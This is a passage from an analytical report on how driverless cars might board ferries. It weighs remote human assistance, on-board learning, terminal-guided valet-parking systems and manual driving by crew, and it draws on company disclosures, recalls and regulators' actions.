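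Aurora and Nuro describe their systems too generally to judge, and Aurora drives trucks on freeways, which are very different from a ferry deck. For all the designs that give only advice, the most promising arrangement is probably for the assistant to interpret the unusual directions and the ADS to learn to respond to a raised palm by itself. The ADS would still need to know about the apron at the end of the ramp, where stopping can be dangerous.

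### When programming a case is worth the money

Whether to program a case or keep asking about it is partly a question of cost. Let E be the yearly cost of encoding a case, which includes collecting examples, training and testing the software, and keeping it up to date. Let n be the number of times the case occurs each year across the fleet. Each time, human help costs h and the delay costs d. A company that always calls a person then pays n(h + d) a year, so encoding is worthwhile when

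E < n(h + d).

In an invented example, encoding ferry loading costs $500,000 a year, while calling a human costs $25 per loading, $5 for the call and $20 for the delay. The two options cost the same at 500,000 ÷ 25 = 20,000 loadings a year, or about 55 a day. A fleet with 2,000 loadings a year would spend $50,000 on calls and delays, a tenth of the cost of encoding. A fleet with 40,000 would spend $1 million and should encode ferry loading instead.

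This simple version assumes that the software always works once written. If it handled only 80% of loadings, the company would still have to pay for help and delay in the rest, and the break-even point would rise to 25,000. If one in 10,000 of the assistants' answers were wrong and caused $50,000 of damage, the average call would cost $5 more, and the break-even point would fall to about 16,700. The cost of the software's mistakes would have to be included in the same way.

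Outsiders cannot apply the rule to real companies, because nobody has published n. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked all seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does allow a rough estimate of the staff cost for city driving. It reports about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week, which works out at less than two minutes of agents' time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver has to be there for the whole ride, so the premise that asking is cheap looks sound in a city, at least for wages.

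A company can also influence n by changing how readily its cars request help. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, explains that cars that request help too often need more staff and may delay trips, while cars that request it too seldom may do something dangerous. He warns against pressing engineers to reduce the number of requests, since they could do it by making the cars less cautious. A low n is therefore a good sign only if the cars still request help when they should.

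### Who pays for the delay, and who shares the cost of programming

The $20 for delay is the least certain number in the example, and much of the harm from a delay may fall on people who have no say in the company's decision. In March 2026 a Waymo car got stuck sideways across a road in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios, a police officer contacted Waymo, got into the car and drove it into a parking garage. The ambulance looked for another route, and the police said there were no serious consequences. Still, the possible harm to an injured person was far greater than the loss of a taxi fare, and a company that counted only its own losses would have set d much too low.

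Ferries usually involve less danger but more people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stuck car holds up 100 vehicles for two minutes, at a cost of 50 cents per vehicle per minute. The delay then costs $100 instead of $20, and the break-even point falls from 20,000 loadings a year to fewer than 4,800. A late sailing costs even more, and the stuck car's owner pays very little of the total.

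Human help can also cost more than $5, or be impossible to get remotely. A car that loses its connection on a closed deck cannot call anyone. The operator would then need a crew member to drive it off, if the car has a steering wheel. In that case, h would include that person's time and training.

E may be lower than it looks because one piece of software can serve many situations. A system that can interpret a beckoning arm is useful at a ferry, in a field used as a car park, and at a junction controlled by a police officer. If ferries account for 2,000 such encounters a year and the other places for 25,000, asking a human at $25 each time would cost $675,000 a year. Encoding gesture recognition for $500,000 would therefore pay for itself, even though ferry loading alone would not justify it.

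The argument from rare cases therefore applies mainly to details specific to ferries, such as where the apron ends or how close together one crew wants the cars. Some of these, like the rule about headlights, are easy to program once somebody has written them down. For the rest, a small fleet would do better to ask a person, at least at first. The answers may also make the details easier to program later, since Motional uses the paths its staff review as training data.

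## The case for a vehicle that resolves the situation itself

Most people who drive onto a ferry for the first time get aboard without trouble, though nobody has given them a list of the situations they might meet there. They rely on gestures they have seen elsewhere, such as beckoning, pointing and a raised palm, and they assume that somebody in a work vest at an entrance is in charge. The case for an automated vehicle that resolves the situation itself is that software can do something similar. Koopman's argument that nobody can list every edge case is a strong objection to hand-written rules, but a weaker one to a system that learns from examples, because such a system can learn what many scenes have in common and apply it to a new one.

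A car that can handle the situation itself also avoids some problems of calling for help. It can brake as soon as the deckhand raises a palm, and it can keep working inside a steel hull without a connection. Once the software can handle a scene, the company can copy that software to every car in the fleet.

Remote assistance can supply the examples the software needs to learn from, because each response to a request shows what the car should have done. If developers can use those responses well enough, the need to call a human will gradually disappear.

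### How a human answer becomes training data

Motional has described this process for its robotaxis. When a car is stuck, for example behind a vehicle that has stopped in a junction, a remote agent can draw a line on the screen for the car to follow. The company then finds out whether following the line got the car clear. Motional keeps the line with the car's record of the scene, including how the software classified nearby road users and how much room the line left around them.

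Engineers can then use these records to train a convolutional neural network, a type of software that finds patterns in images and similar data, to generate paths. Nobody has to label the records by hand, because the line the agent drew serves as the label. A line that failed to free the car is also useful as an example of what not to do. The next time a car gets stuck in a similar scene, the network proposes a path and an agent reviews it. Motional can also test a new version of the software by having it make suggestions to agents before installing it in the cars.

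On a ferry, this would probably work best for problems of geometry, such as getting round a broken-down car in a holding lane. A deckhand's gestures are harder to learn from. If the car records that a person is three metres ahead but not where that person's arm is, the network would receive the same input whether the worker pointed left or right, even though the agent drew a different line in each case. No amount of such data would teach it the difference. The engineers would also have to record the arm's movement, probably for several seconds.

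They would also need a different measure of success. Motional counts a line as successful if the car gets clear, which makes sense for an obstacle, but a car could get clear of a ferry ramp and still park among the vehicles for the wrong island. The company would learn of the mistake only if the crew reported it.

Motional accepts that some events are too rare for this method. For example, a car might encounter a mattress that has fallen off a truck and blocked a lane only once a year. Motional suggests that such cases may not be worth the effort, which is consistent with the break-even rule for small fleets.

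### What the companies' figures can and cannot show

The most specific evidence of progress is that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6% of Motional's remote interactions. Motional's letter to Senator Markey contains no totals, so the table starts from a hypothetical 1,000 interactions in 2022 and shows three very different scenarios for a later year, all consistent with these shares.

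| Case | Obstacle interactions | Other interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Later, if other interactions did not change | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| Later, if the total did not change | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Later, if obstacle interactions did not change | 900 | 14,100 | 15,000 |

If interactions for other reasons stayed level, the total need for help fell by almost 90%. If the total stayed level, the cars needed people as often as before, but for different reasons. Help with obstacles could have stayed level only if the total grew fifteenfold, which is unlikely unless the fleet drove far more. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Motional's cars became better at passing obstacles, but the figures don't show that they need less help overall.

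They also do not show that learning from agents' answers caused the improvement. Motional credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles, and says its use of agents' paths is "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time". According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional's vehicles typically operate with a person on board to supervise, who may deal with some difficulties that would otherwise lead to a remote request. A stationary obstacle is also an easier case than a ferry worker, who moves and expects a response.

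Waymo claimed in its letter to the senator that improvements to the ADS had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expected the reduction to continue, but it gave no figures. A lower rate per mile would be good evidence of better software if the cars still drove on the same kinds of road, but Waymo added freeways in 2025. Suppose its cars sent ten requests per 1,000 miles in cities and two per 1,000 on freeways. If freeways grew from none of the mileage to a quarter of it, the average would fall from ten to eight without any improvement in the software.

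The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls, as with Waymo's crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because there were more cars. The rate matters most to a passenger, but a ferry operator would also care about the total number of stuck cars, since each one holds up a ramp.

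Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This is encouraging because it suggests that many requests come from brief doubt that a little more observation removes. But a request might count as resolved because the car worked out what to do, because the truck in its way drove off, or because the car settled on a wrong interpretation. At a ferry, a car that waited until the deckhand gave up and waved the next lane forward would no longer need an answer, though it would have missed its turn.

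Waymo's reported figures give a rough upper limit on how often its remote agents can help its cars. The company reported about 70 agents on duty and more than 4 million driverless miles a week, which is about 340 miles for every hour an agent works. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, since agents also wait for work, but it could be one request every 5 miles or one every 500. The cars clearly do most of their driving alone, but how often they need a person in an unusual scene remains unknown.

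### Why outsiders cannot check

Senator Markey asked the companies how often their remote staff become involved and in what share of those sessions staff input changes what the vehicle does. Both numbers would have helped, but none of the seven companies gave either. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said only that the frequency "varies". Tesla left the question out of its reply, and Nuro cited security, privacy and confidential information. Waymo has the figures, broken down by city and time of day, but considers them trade secrets and argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging the system.

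May Mobility gave a better reason, which was that the companies have no standard way to count sessions, so their numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. This is true of a single total, because a cautious system that requests confirmation more often would look worse than a careless one. The companies could address this by agreeing on definitions and publishing the number of requests per 1,000 miles, the share a person answered, the share where the answer changed the car's plan, and the type of scene. A ferry operator could then look up how often cars need help with people who direct traffic by hand.

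The senator's office argues that without such data the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Secrecy doesn't prove that the cars need a lot of help, because a company with excellent figures might also want to hide them from competitors. But it means the best evidence that vehicles can resolve situations themselves comes from companies that benefit from that conclusion. The evidence against it comes mostly from recalls and regulators, which cover the failures but not the much larger number of situations that went well.

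### Closed lanes and a police road block

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in 13 incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco area, where they drove between the cones. One passenger told CBS he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up.

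Waymo paused freeway trips and issued a recall, which for a robotaxi company can mean new software for its own cars. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. An unofficial copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives 16 June as the start date of the software update, which was meant to make the cars detect such zones and stay out of them.

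The problem continued after the update. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that another tried to get past police cars on Interstate 280 the next day. The California Highway Patrol was holding a "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to stop anyone passing while workers clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers and that they had no communication with Waymo about it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

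On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Until then it may test on freeways only with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states, but its cars still drive on ordinary streets.

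On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, which Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

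Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he didn't know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one in California. He saw police cars swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. He had never learned a rule for this, but he understood enough about police cars to do the right thing. The case for learning has to explain why Waymo's car, with a large fleet's experience behind it, still tried to pass.

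The incidents don't prove that software can't generalise, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars handled correctly in the same weeks, and 11 failures could be a small share of them. The stronger evidence against the company is that its cars drove into construction zones again a few months after an update meant to stop that. Similarly, Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating came after the company said it had installed the remedy. So training a system on known failures may not teach it what those failures have in common.

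The comparison with ferries is only an inference. On a vehicle deck, as in a construction zone, cones and workers override the painted lines. But a car on the deck moves slowly and can usually stop without the danger that braking for a closed lane poses in fast traffic. However, people on foot are much closer to it.

### When the car does not ask

None of the reports on the freeway incidents states whether the cars requested help, but a car that failed to recognise a construction zone probably would not have requested help with it. At several companies, nobody else would have noticed that it needed help. Waymo writes that its agents do not watch the cars to decide when to step in. Tesla's staff connect to a vehicle only when their software assigns them a request, although a passenger can also ask for help.

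Some of the other failures happened after the car had detected that something was wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that on faster roads a car might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop. Such a car has the information it needs to call a human but does not treat the situation as serious enough to do so.

A simple calculation shows how sure a car should be before it acts alone. Let p be the probability that it has interpreted the scene correctly, W the average cost of a wrong move, and A the cost of asking a person, including the delay. If it moves, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. Moving is therefore cheaper than asking when

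p > 1 − A/W.

With the invented figures of $25 for asking and $50,000 for a wrong move on a ramp, p must be above 0.9995, so the car may be wrong at most once in 2,000 times. If the car has no connection and a crew member must come and resolve the situation at a cost of $1,000, the threshold drops to 0.98. This is an argument for a capable car on a closed deck, because acting on a good but imperfect interpretation makes more sense when a person is harder to reach.

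The rule works only if the software's estimate of p is right. Suppose its confidence is 99.99% in scenes where it is correct only 95% of the time. The car will move without asking, at an expected cost of $2,500 each time, when a $25 request would have avoided it.

The freeway failures are as much a problem for people who want the car to call a human as for those who want it to cope alone, because both need software that can tell an ordinary scene from one it does not understand. A car with that ability but few others could be safe at a ferry terminal, though annoying to deal with. Without it, even a car that can interpret many gestures is dangerous when it meets an unfamiliar one.

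Ferry terminals are easier to plan for than construction sites because they stay in the same place. A company could program its cars to contact a remote assistant whenever they enter a terminal on the map, even if the software has detected no problem. Every loading would then require a call, but the car would no longer have to detect when it needs help. This would not work for a field used as a car park for one afternoon, unless somebody told the company beforehand.

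### From an officer's palm to a ferry deck

Of these incidents, the recall over hand signals is the closest to ferry loading. AutoSpies gives the only detailed account of the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. Officers were directing traffic at a junction, and the Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

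The car responded correctly to a hand signal on a public street, unless a remote assistant interpreted the signal for it, which neither report mentions. It failed later because the instruction to stop no longer affected what it did once the person who gave it was out of sight. A human driver would assume that the instruction still applied. Brooks's example of an officer who tells several cars in what order to go also requires this kind of memory, which a test using single pictures of gestures would not measure.

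Waymo's school bus recall involved a similar error. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on before the bus had turned off its red lights or folded away its stop arm. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up certain vehicles, including school buses, which may be why they moved. A developer who wanted to please ferry operators could cause the same problem by designing cars to avoid blocking the ramp.

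On a vehicle deck, people and vans often pass between the car and the deckhand. One rule would cover many of these cases: after a signal to stop, the car should stay stopped until the same person, or someone who has clearly taken over, signals it to go. If no signal comes within about half a minute, the car should call a remote assistant instead of treating the way as clear. The rule needs an exception for the apron. A developer does not need thousands of ferry loadings to write this rule, though the software must still recognise the deckhand again after a van passes.

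Recognition scores that sound high may not be enough. Suppose a car has to interpret eight signals between the ticket booth and its place on deck. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only 66% of loadings without an error. At 99% the figure is 92%, and at 99.9% it is just over 99%. Some errors are also more serious than others, since a car that mistakes "come forward" for "stop" wastes time, but one that makes the reverse error may hit somebody. A useful test for ferries would report these errors separately and include gloves, poor light, two workers who signal at once, and gestures meant for the car behind.

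Motional's method, in which software proposes and a person approves, would be a sensible way to gather such evidence. At each loading, the software would identify the lane the deckhand seemed to mean, and an agent watching the video would confirm or correct its choice. To be 95% confident that the software was wrong less than once in 2,000 loadings, the company would need about 6,000 in a row without a mistake, because (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 is about 0.05. These would have to include different ships and crews, since the company would learn little about a small island terminal in Scotland from 6,000 loadings in Seattle.

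A large robotaxi fleet could collect 6,000 encounters with traffic police fairly quickly. Waymo took about six months after the crash in May to complete its update, but every car in the fleet then had the new software. A fleet with 2,000 ferry loadings a year would need three years to collect 6,000, and might have to start again after a major software change. A person would have to check every loading throughout that time.

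## The case for changing the site or keeping the vehicle out

An ADS needs thousands of supervised loadings to learn to interpret a deckhand, or a connection to ask a remote person for help. Neither is necessary if the car never has to interpret the deckhand. The developer or the ferry operator can keep the car out of the terminal, the terminal can send it instructions directly, or a ferry worker can take control of it.

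### Ending the trip at the gate

The simplest policy is for the developer to end the operational design domain at the terminal entrance. If the car has a steering wheel and a licensed person on board, that person drives it onto the ship. This needs no new technology and costs the developer almost nothing. California's DMV took the same approach when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the freeways.

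The car has to reject the trip early, though, because stopping at the tollbooth would block everyone behind it. It needs somewhere to drop off its passengers and turn round before it joins the queue, which on a busy day may begin far outside the terminal.

On an island reachable only by ferry, keeping automated vehicles off the boat makes travel harder for their passengers. A commuter with one bag can get out, walk aboard and take another car on the far side, if there is one. This is much harder for someone with a wheelchair or a week's shopping, and hardest for a person who bought a driverless car because they cannot drive. Even a taxi fleet that stays on the island has to get there by ferry once, and some of its cars will have to leave again for major repairs. A flatbed truck could carry cars on these rare trips, but could hardly do so every day.

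Exclusion also assumes that somebody on board can take over. A delivery van with nobody in it has to stay on the mainland, and so does a car without a steering wheel, whoever is inside. Either could still enter the terminal by mistake, so the terminal needs some way to move it.

Keeping the vehicle out works only for places the developer knows about in advance, and so does a rule to call a remote assistant at every mapped terminal. Neither helps at a junction where a police officer has just started directing traffic.

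### How a garage can drive a car

Some parking garages already use the second approach, in which the site guides the car. In November 2022, Germany's motor transport authority approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for commercial use in a garage at Stuttgart Airport, according to Bosch's *World first*. Sensors in the garage monitor the route and its surroundings, and the car moves according to the information it receives. It can also drive up and down the ramps between floors.

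The German car industry's association, VDA, published a detailed specification for this type of system in March 2023. Under VDA's *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, a trip to a parking space goes roughly as follows:

1. The driver leaves the car in a drop-off area and confirms that no people or animals are inside. The car must be locked, with its windows shut and enough fuel or charge for 30 minutes or 5 km.
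2. The car connects to the garage's control system over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. Each side checks the other's digital certificate, so that a stranger cannot pose as the garage.
3. The car flashes a code with its turn indicators. This shows the garage which physical car it is connected to, since it might otherwise steer the wrong one. A short code takes about 3.4 seconds.
4. The car reports its model, which tells the garage its dimensions and braking distance.
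5. The garage plans a route and sends it in short pieces. In one version the car steers itself along the path, and in others the garage sends the steering and acceleration commands. In the first version, the car stops at the end of each piece unless the next one has arrived.
6. The garage also sends a stream of driving permissions. Each one limits the car's direction, speed and turning, and expires within a second. The car checks its own movement against the latest permission at least every 20 milliseconds and brakes as hard as it can if it breaks a limit or the permission runs out.
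7. At the parking space, the car secures itself against rolling and switches off. If it goes ten seconds without a valid permission on the way, it abandons the trip.

The top speed is 10 km/h. At that speed, the car travels 2.8 metres in the one second the system allows, at most, between an obstacle appearing and the car starting to brake. Braking according to VDA's guideline takes another 1.5 metres, so the car needs up to 4.3 metres to stop. At 2 km/h it needs only about 0.8 metres, which suits a crowded vehicle deck much better.

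Under VDA's arrangement, the garage's control system is responsible for preventing damage from the car's movement while it guides the car, provided the car meets the requirements set for it. Washington State Ferries holds each driver responsible even when the crew helps with a manoeuvre. A ferry operator that adopted VDA's arrangement would take on a risk that it now leaves to its customers, and would presumably have to insure it.

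Even in a garage designed for automated vehicles, the specification provides for human help. VDA gives the example of two cars that meet head-on at a bottleneck, where a remote operator gives one of them a new route. The garage must also be able to send someone to drive or tow a car that the system can no longer move.

Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) reported that the approval for commercial use covered only this garage, for owners of two Mercedes models built since July 2022. At the time, Bosch wanted to equip several hundred garages worldwide within a few years, and Brook-Jones (2023), in *Bosch and APCOA to expand automated valet parking service in Germany*, reported plans for 15 more in Germany. These announcements don't show how widely drivers use the service.

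### From new cars to a ferry deck

Car factories have an easier version of the problem. BMW Group's *Automated driving in the factory* describes new cars that drive more than a kilometre from the assembly to the finishing area at its plant in Dingolfing, Germany. They rely on laser scanners and other sensors along the route instead of their own. BMW Group's *High tech in production* adds that the system works whatever equipment a customer has ordered and that the Leipzig plant uses it too. This is good evidence that a site can guide a car that has no ADS. But BMW makes the cars, owns the route and decides who may walk there. A ferry operator controls only the route, which it shares with the public.

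Ports are a closer comparison to ferry loading. Automotive Logistics' *'AutoLog' project sees VW test automated vehicle driving to optimise logistics* reports tests of driverless new cars at Emden, a German port that handles more than a million vehicles a year. Unikie's *Automated Vehicle Logistics and Yard Marshalling* describes the demonstration as taking place in mixed traffic in gated areas. Unikie also argues that cars with an ADS will still need guidance in crowded yards, but it sells such guidance.

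The closest case is from the Rotterdam terminal of DFDS, a ferry and freight company. Highways News reports that a driverless terminal tractor, a truck that moves trailers around a port, drove on and off a ship there. This demonstration suggests that a driverless vehicle can handle a ship's ramp, but a terminal tractor has an advantage over a visitor's car because its developers can prepare it for one terminal and the ships that call there.

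A ferry terminal that followed VDA's specification would partly solve each of the five difficulties with loading a ferry. The right-hand column is mostly inference, since the specification covers parking facilities and does not mention ships.

| Difficulty | What guidance from the site would solve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The site's sensors find people and obstacles, and the car has no gestures to interpret | The sensors may miss ropes and chains |
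| Authority | Instructions come over a connection that the car has verified | A deckhand who wants something different needs a way to change the instruction |
| Social convention | The operator enters its own customs once for all cars | General rules can clash with them, such as VDA's rule to keep headlights on and Wightlink's request to turn them off |
| Geometry | The site knows the size of each car | VDA rules out trailers and bike carriers, which holidaymakers often bring |
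| Lost signal | A local network covers the whole route | Every ship needs the network too, including the replacements |

Unlike a garage, a ship moves, but VDA gives every position in a coordinate system fixed to the building. A deck rises and falls with the tide and shifts as the ship loads, so a path that was correct at low tide could miss the ramp a few hours later. The terminal would have to keep measuring where the ship is, or hand the car over to a second system on board.

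Braking is a problem for this design too, because a car that loses its connection brakes, which is right almost everywhere in a garage but could leave the car standing on the apron. The site can reduce this risk by keeping each car off the ramp until there is room for it on deck. It can also stop the ship from leaving while a car is on the apron, which neither a remote assistant nor the car can easily do. A system that tracked every vehicle, including those with human drivers, could have shown the ramp and tower workers at Departure Bay whether a car was on the apron.

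Mixed traffic would probably cause the most trouble day to day. VDA allows guided cars to share the space with people and ordinary cars, but asks for at least a metre between a moving car and anyone in its path. A guided car would keep stopping if a deckhand walked backwards in front of it, beckoning. The crew would have to learn to step aside for some cars and beckon to others. They would also have to tell the system about every late change of plan.

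Loading all the guided cars in one group would keep them apart from the others. VDA calls this exclusive traffic, and it requires gates, barriers and a flat surface free of anything larger than a golf ball. A ferry crew might manage that in part of a holding area, but probably not on a working deck. Passengers would still have to get out on shore and walk aboard, because the car must be empty.

### A ferry worker at the controls

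In the third approach, a trained worker drives the car aboard, so much less equipment is needed. Dock workers already drive many kinds of new cars through vehicle ports, so the skill is not rare. The worker also knows the crew's usual practices and doesn't need a connection to the shore. If loading a car takes three minutes, including the walk back, and the worker costs $40 an hour, labour costs $2 per car.

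Access is harder, because developers build driverless cars to keep strangers out of the driver's seat. In VDA's system, an attempt to open a door from outside or turn the steering wheel ends the automated trip. The specification leaves the owner and the garage to agree beforehand whether staff may get in and drive. If the owner refuses, the garage must have another way to move the car. A ferry operator could ask for the same consent when it sells the ticket. It would need a way to unlock the car and switch it to manual driving, even inside the hull. Police officers and firefighters have moved robotaxis in emergencies, but a ferry worker would do it on every sailing.

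A car without a steering wheel would need a handheld control. The worker could walk beside the car, holding down a button to move it and letting go to stop it. Under SAE International's definitions, that worker would be a remote driver, like someone who parks a car with a key fob. A short-range radio link should work on a closed deck, since the worker and the car are both inside. At 2 km/h, about half walking pace, the car would stop within around 24 centimetres once it began to brake, so the worker could place it almost as precisely as the crew wanted.

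Such a device could also hurt people. A worker walking beside a moving car on a full deck can end up between it and the next car, or in the way of another vehicle. Ferry workers have died in loading accidents that involved ordinary drivers. The control should stop the car whenever the worker is too close to its path.

Someone who stole a device could also use it to move any car in the terminal. VDA lists theft by forged commands among the threats that designers must guard against, and its safeguards would also apply here. The control could work for only one car and one sailing, with a permission that expires unless the terminal keeps renewing it. A low speed limit would make the device less useful for stealing a car, but a thief could still use it to block a ramp.

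If a car scrapes a bulkhead, insurance depends on who was controlling it. A worker driving from the seat is clearly in control, but if the worker only holds down a button and the car chooses the path, each side can blame the other. VDA requires both the car and the garage to record what happened, including their messages to each other, and suggests keeping the data for at least a week after the owner gets the car back. A ferry would need similar records, since a passenger may not notice a scratch until after driving off.

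### Few terminals, many carmakers

The best argument for changing the site is that there are far fewer ferry terminals than situations a car might meet, and perhaps fewer terminals than car models. Suppose 30 carmakers want to serve 20 terminals. If each pair needs its own arrangement, they must negotiate 600. With a common standard, each carmaker and each terminal builds one connection, for a total of 50.

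In practice a standard saves less than this. VDA's specification is voluntary, and although it defines the messages, the carmaker and the company that guides the cars still have to keep a list of approved models, compare their analyses of what could go wrong, and agree on how to exchange certificates.

Agreeing on a standard can also be slow. Japan proposed an international standard for automated valet parking in April 2017, according to METI, its economy ministry. ISO published the first part, ISO 23374-1, more than six years later, in July 2023. It applies to unoccupied cars in a prescribed area of a parking facility and excludes cars that users send off without handing them to a service provider (ISO, 2023). A ferry terminal could act as the service provider, but somebody would have to extend the standard to ramps and ships. Unikie's *Rethink your vehicle logistics operations* also lists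 ISO 12768, a standard for automated valet driving systems, so a ferry operator would first have to choose which standard to build on.

Until carmakers and terminals settle on a standard, even a very capable robotaxi may be unable to use a terminal equipped to send instructions to vehicles, because it has no way to accept them. Carmakers and terminals each have little reason to add this capability before the other does. The Finnish research centre VTT (2021) pointed out that ports will have to prepare for autonomous vehicles at their gates, and that the steps depend on how far a port has already digitalised its work. A terminal with an electronic loading plan has less to change than one where an employee keeps the plan in their head.

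The cost per car depends heavily on traffic. If sensors and networks for a terminal and its ships cost $400,000 a year, an invented figure, and 2,000 driverless cars board there, each loading costs $200. A call to a remote assistant cost $25 in the earlier example, including the delay, so the equipment breaks even at 16,000 loadings a year, or about 44 a day. A busy route might reach this once driverless cars are common, since cars from every maker count towards the total, but a small island with a single holding lane probably never would.

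A cheaper version would leave the driving to the ADS and send it only the information the deckhand now gives by hand signal. The ticket system could send the car its lane, and the crew could later send a deck plan with a path and a stopping point. The ship would need a way to send these messages but no sensors to track the car, and passengers could stay in their seats. The ADS would still have to watch for people and stop for a raised palm, and the crew would need a quick way to correct the messages when the plan changed. The organiser of a field car park could send messages in the same format from a phone, if the cars accepted it.

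## How long it takes a human to step in

A terminal without any of this equipment still needs a person when a driverless car gets stuck on its ramp, and the disruption depends mostly on how long that person takes. Companies asked how fast their remote help is tend to give the network latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote centre. This is usually a fraction of a second, but the car may stay stuck for ten seconds or half an hour because sending the message is only a small part of the work.

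### From doubt to movement

The response delay is the time from when the car needs help to when it moves again. It has seven parts, and the times given here are invented for all of them except transmission. The transmission time is twice Waymo's median one-way latency from its US centres, because the video has to reach the agent and the answer has to come back.

| Part | What happens at the ferry ramp | Time |
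|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The ADS finds that it cannot tell which lane the worker means | 3 s |
| Waiting for an agent | The company's software looks for someone free and qualified | 1 s |
| Connecting | The video opens on the agent's screen | 1 s |
| Understanding | The agent works out where the car is and what the wave means | 4 s |
| Deciding | The agent chooses a lane and enters it | 2 s |
| Transmitting | The video travels to the agent and the answer travels back | 0.3 s |
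| Moving | The ADS checks the answer and the car pulls away | 0.7 s |

The total is 12 seconds. Eliminating network delay would save 0.3 seconds, which is less than an agent would lose by rewinding the video once to see where the worker first pointed.

A car can take much longer than three seconds to notice that it needs help if the developer has programmed it to wait in case the scene resolves itself. A 20-second wait alone is longer than the whole twelve-second example. But Waymo's cars may also send a request while they are still driving, which can hide the delay. In the example, nine of the twelve seconds come after the request, so a car that sent it nine seconds before reaching the worker would not have to wait, provided that it could already see the gesture. At 5 mph, it would have to see the gesture from about 20 metres away.

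Waiting for an agent is short when someone is idle, but it can become the longest part when many cars need help at once.

Whether the human assists or drives remotely affects the delay after they connect to the vehicle. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues also make this distinction in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024). A remote assistant can give one answer and disconnect, while a remote driver has to understand the scene well enough to drive through it and depends on the network for every steering movement.

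Even a single answer can arrive too late. The ferry worker doesn't know that the car is waiting for an agent, and after ten seconds may give up on it and beckon the next lane. The agent's answer, "he means you", was correct when the agent looked at the video but is then wrong, and the ADS, which could not interpret the gesture, probably can't tell that it no longer applies. The agent should therefore keep watching until the car has moved, which takes a few more seconds of staff time but does not delay the car.

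### What the companies disclosed

Besides network latency, Senator Markey asked the seven companies for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to interact with it, and from the human's input until the vehicle acts on it. Together these would cover most of the delay. No company gave a figure for that delay in its letter. Waymo came closest, writing that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". It explained that latency is separate from the time needed to assign a request, review it and respond.

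The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the latency figures from the letters and from later correspondence with the companies.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not stated |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms from agent to vehicle | Not stated |
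| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |

Motional's two figures probably differ because the vehicle sends video while the agent sends back only a short instruction.

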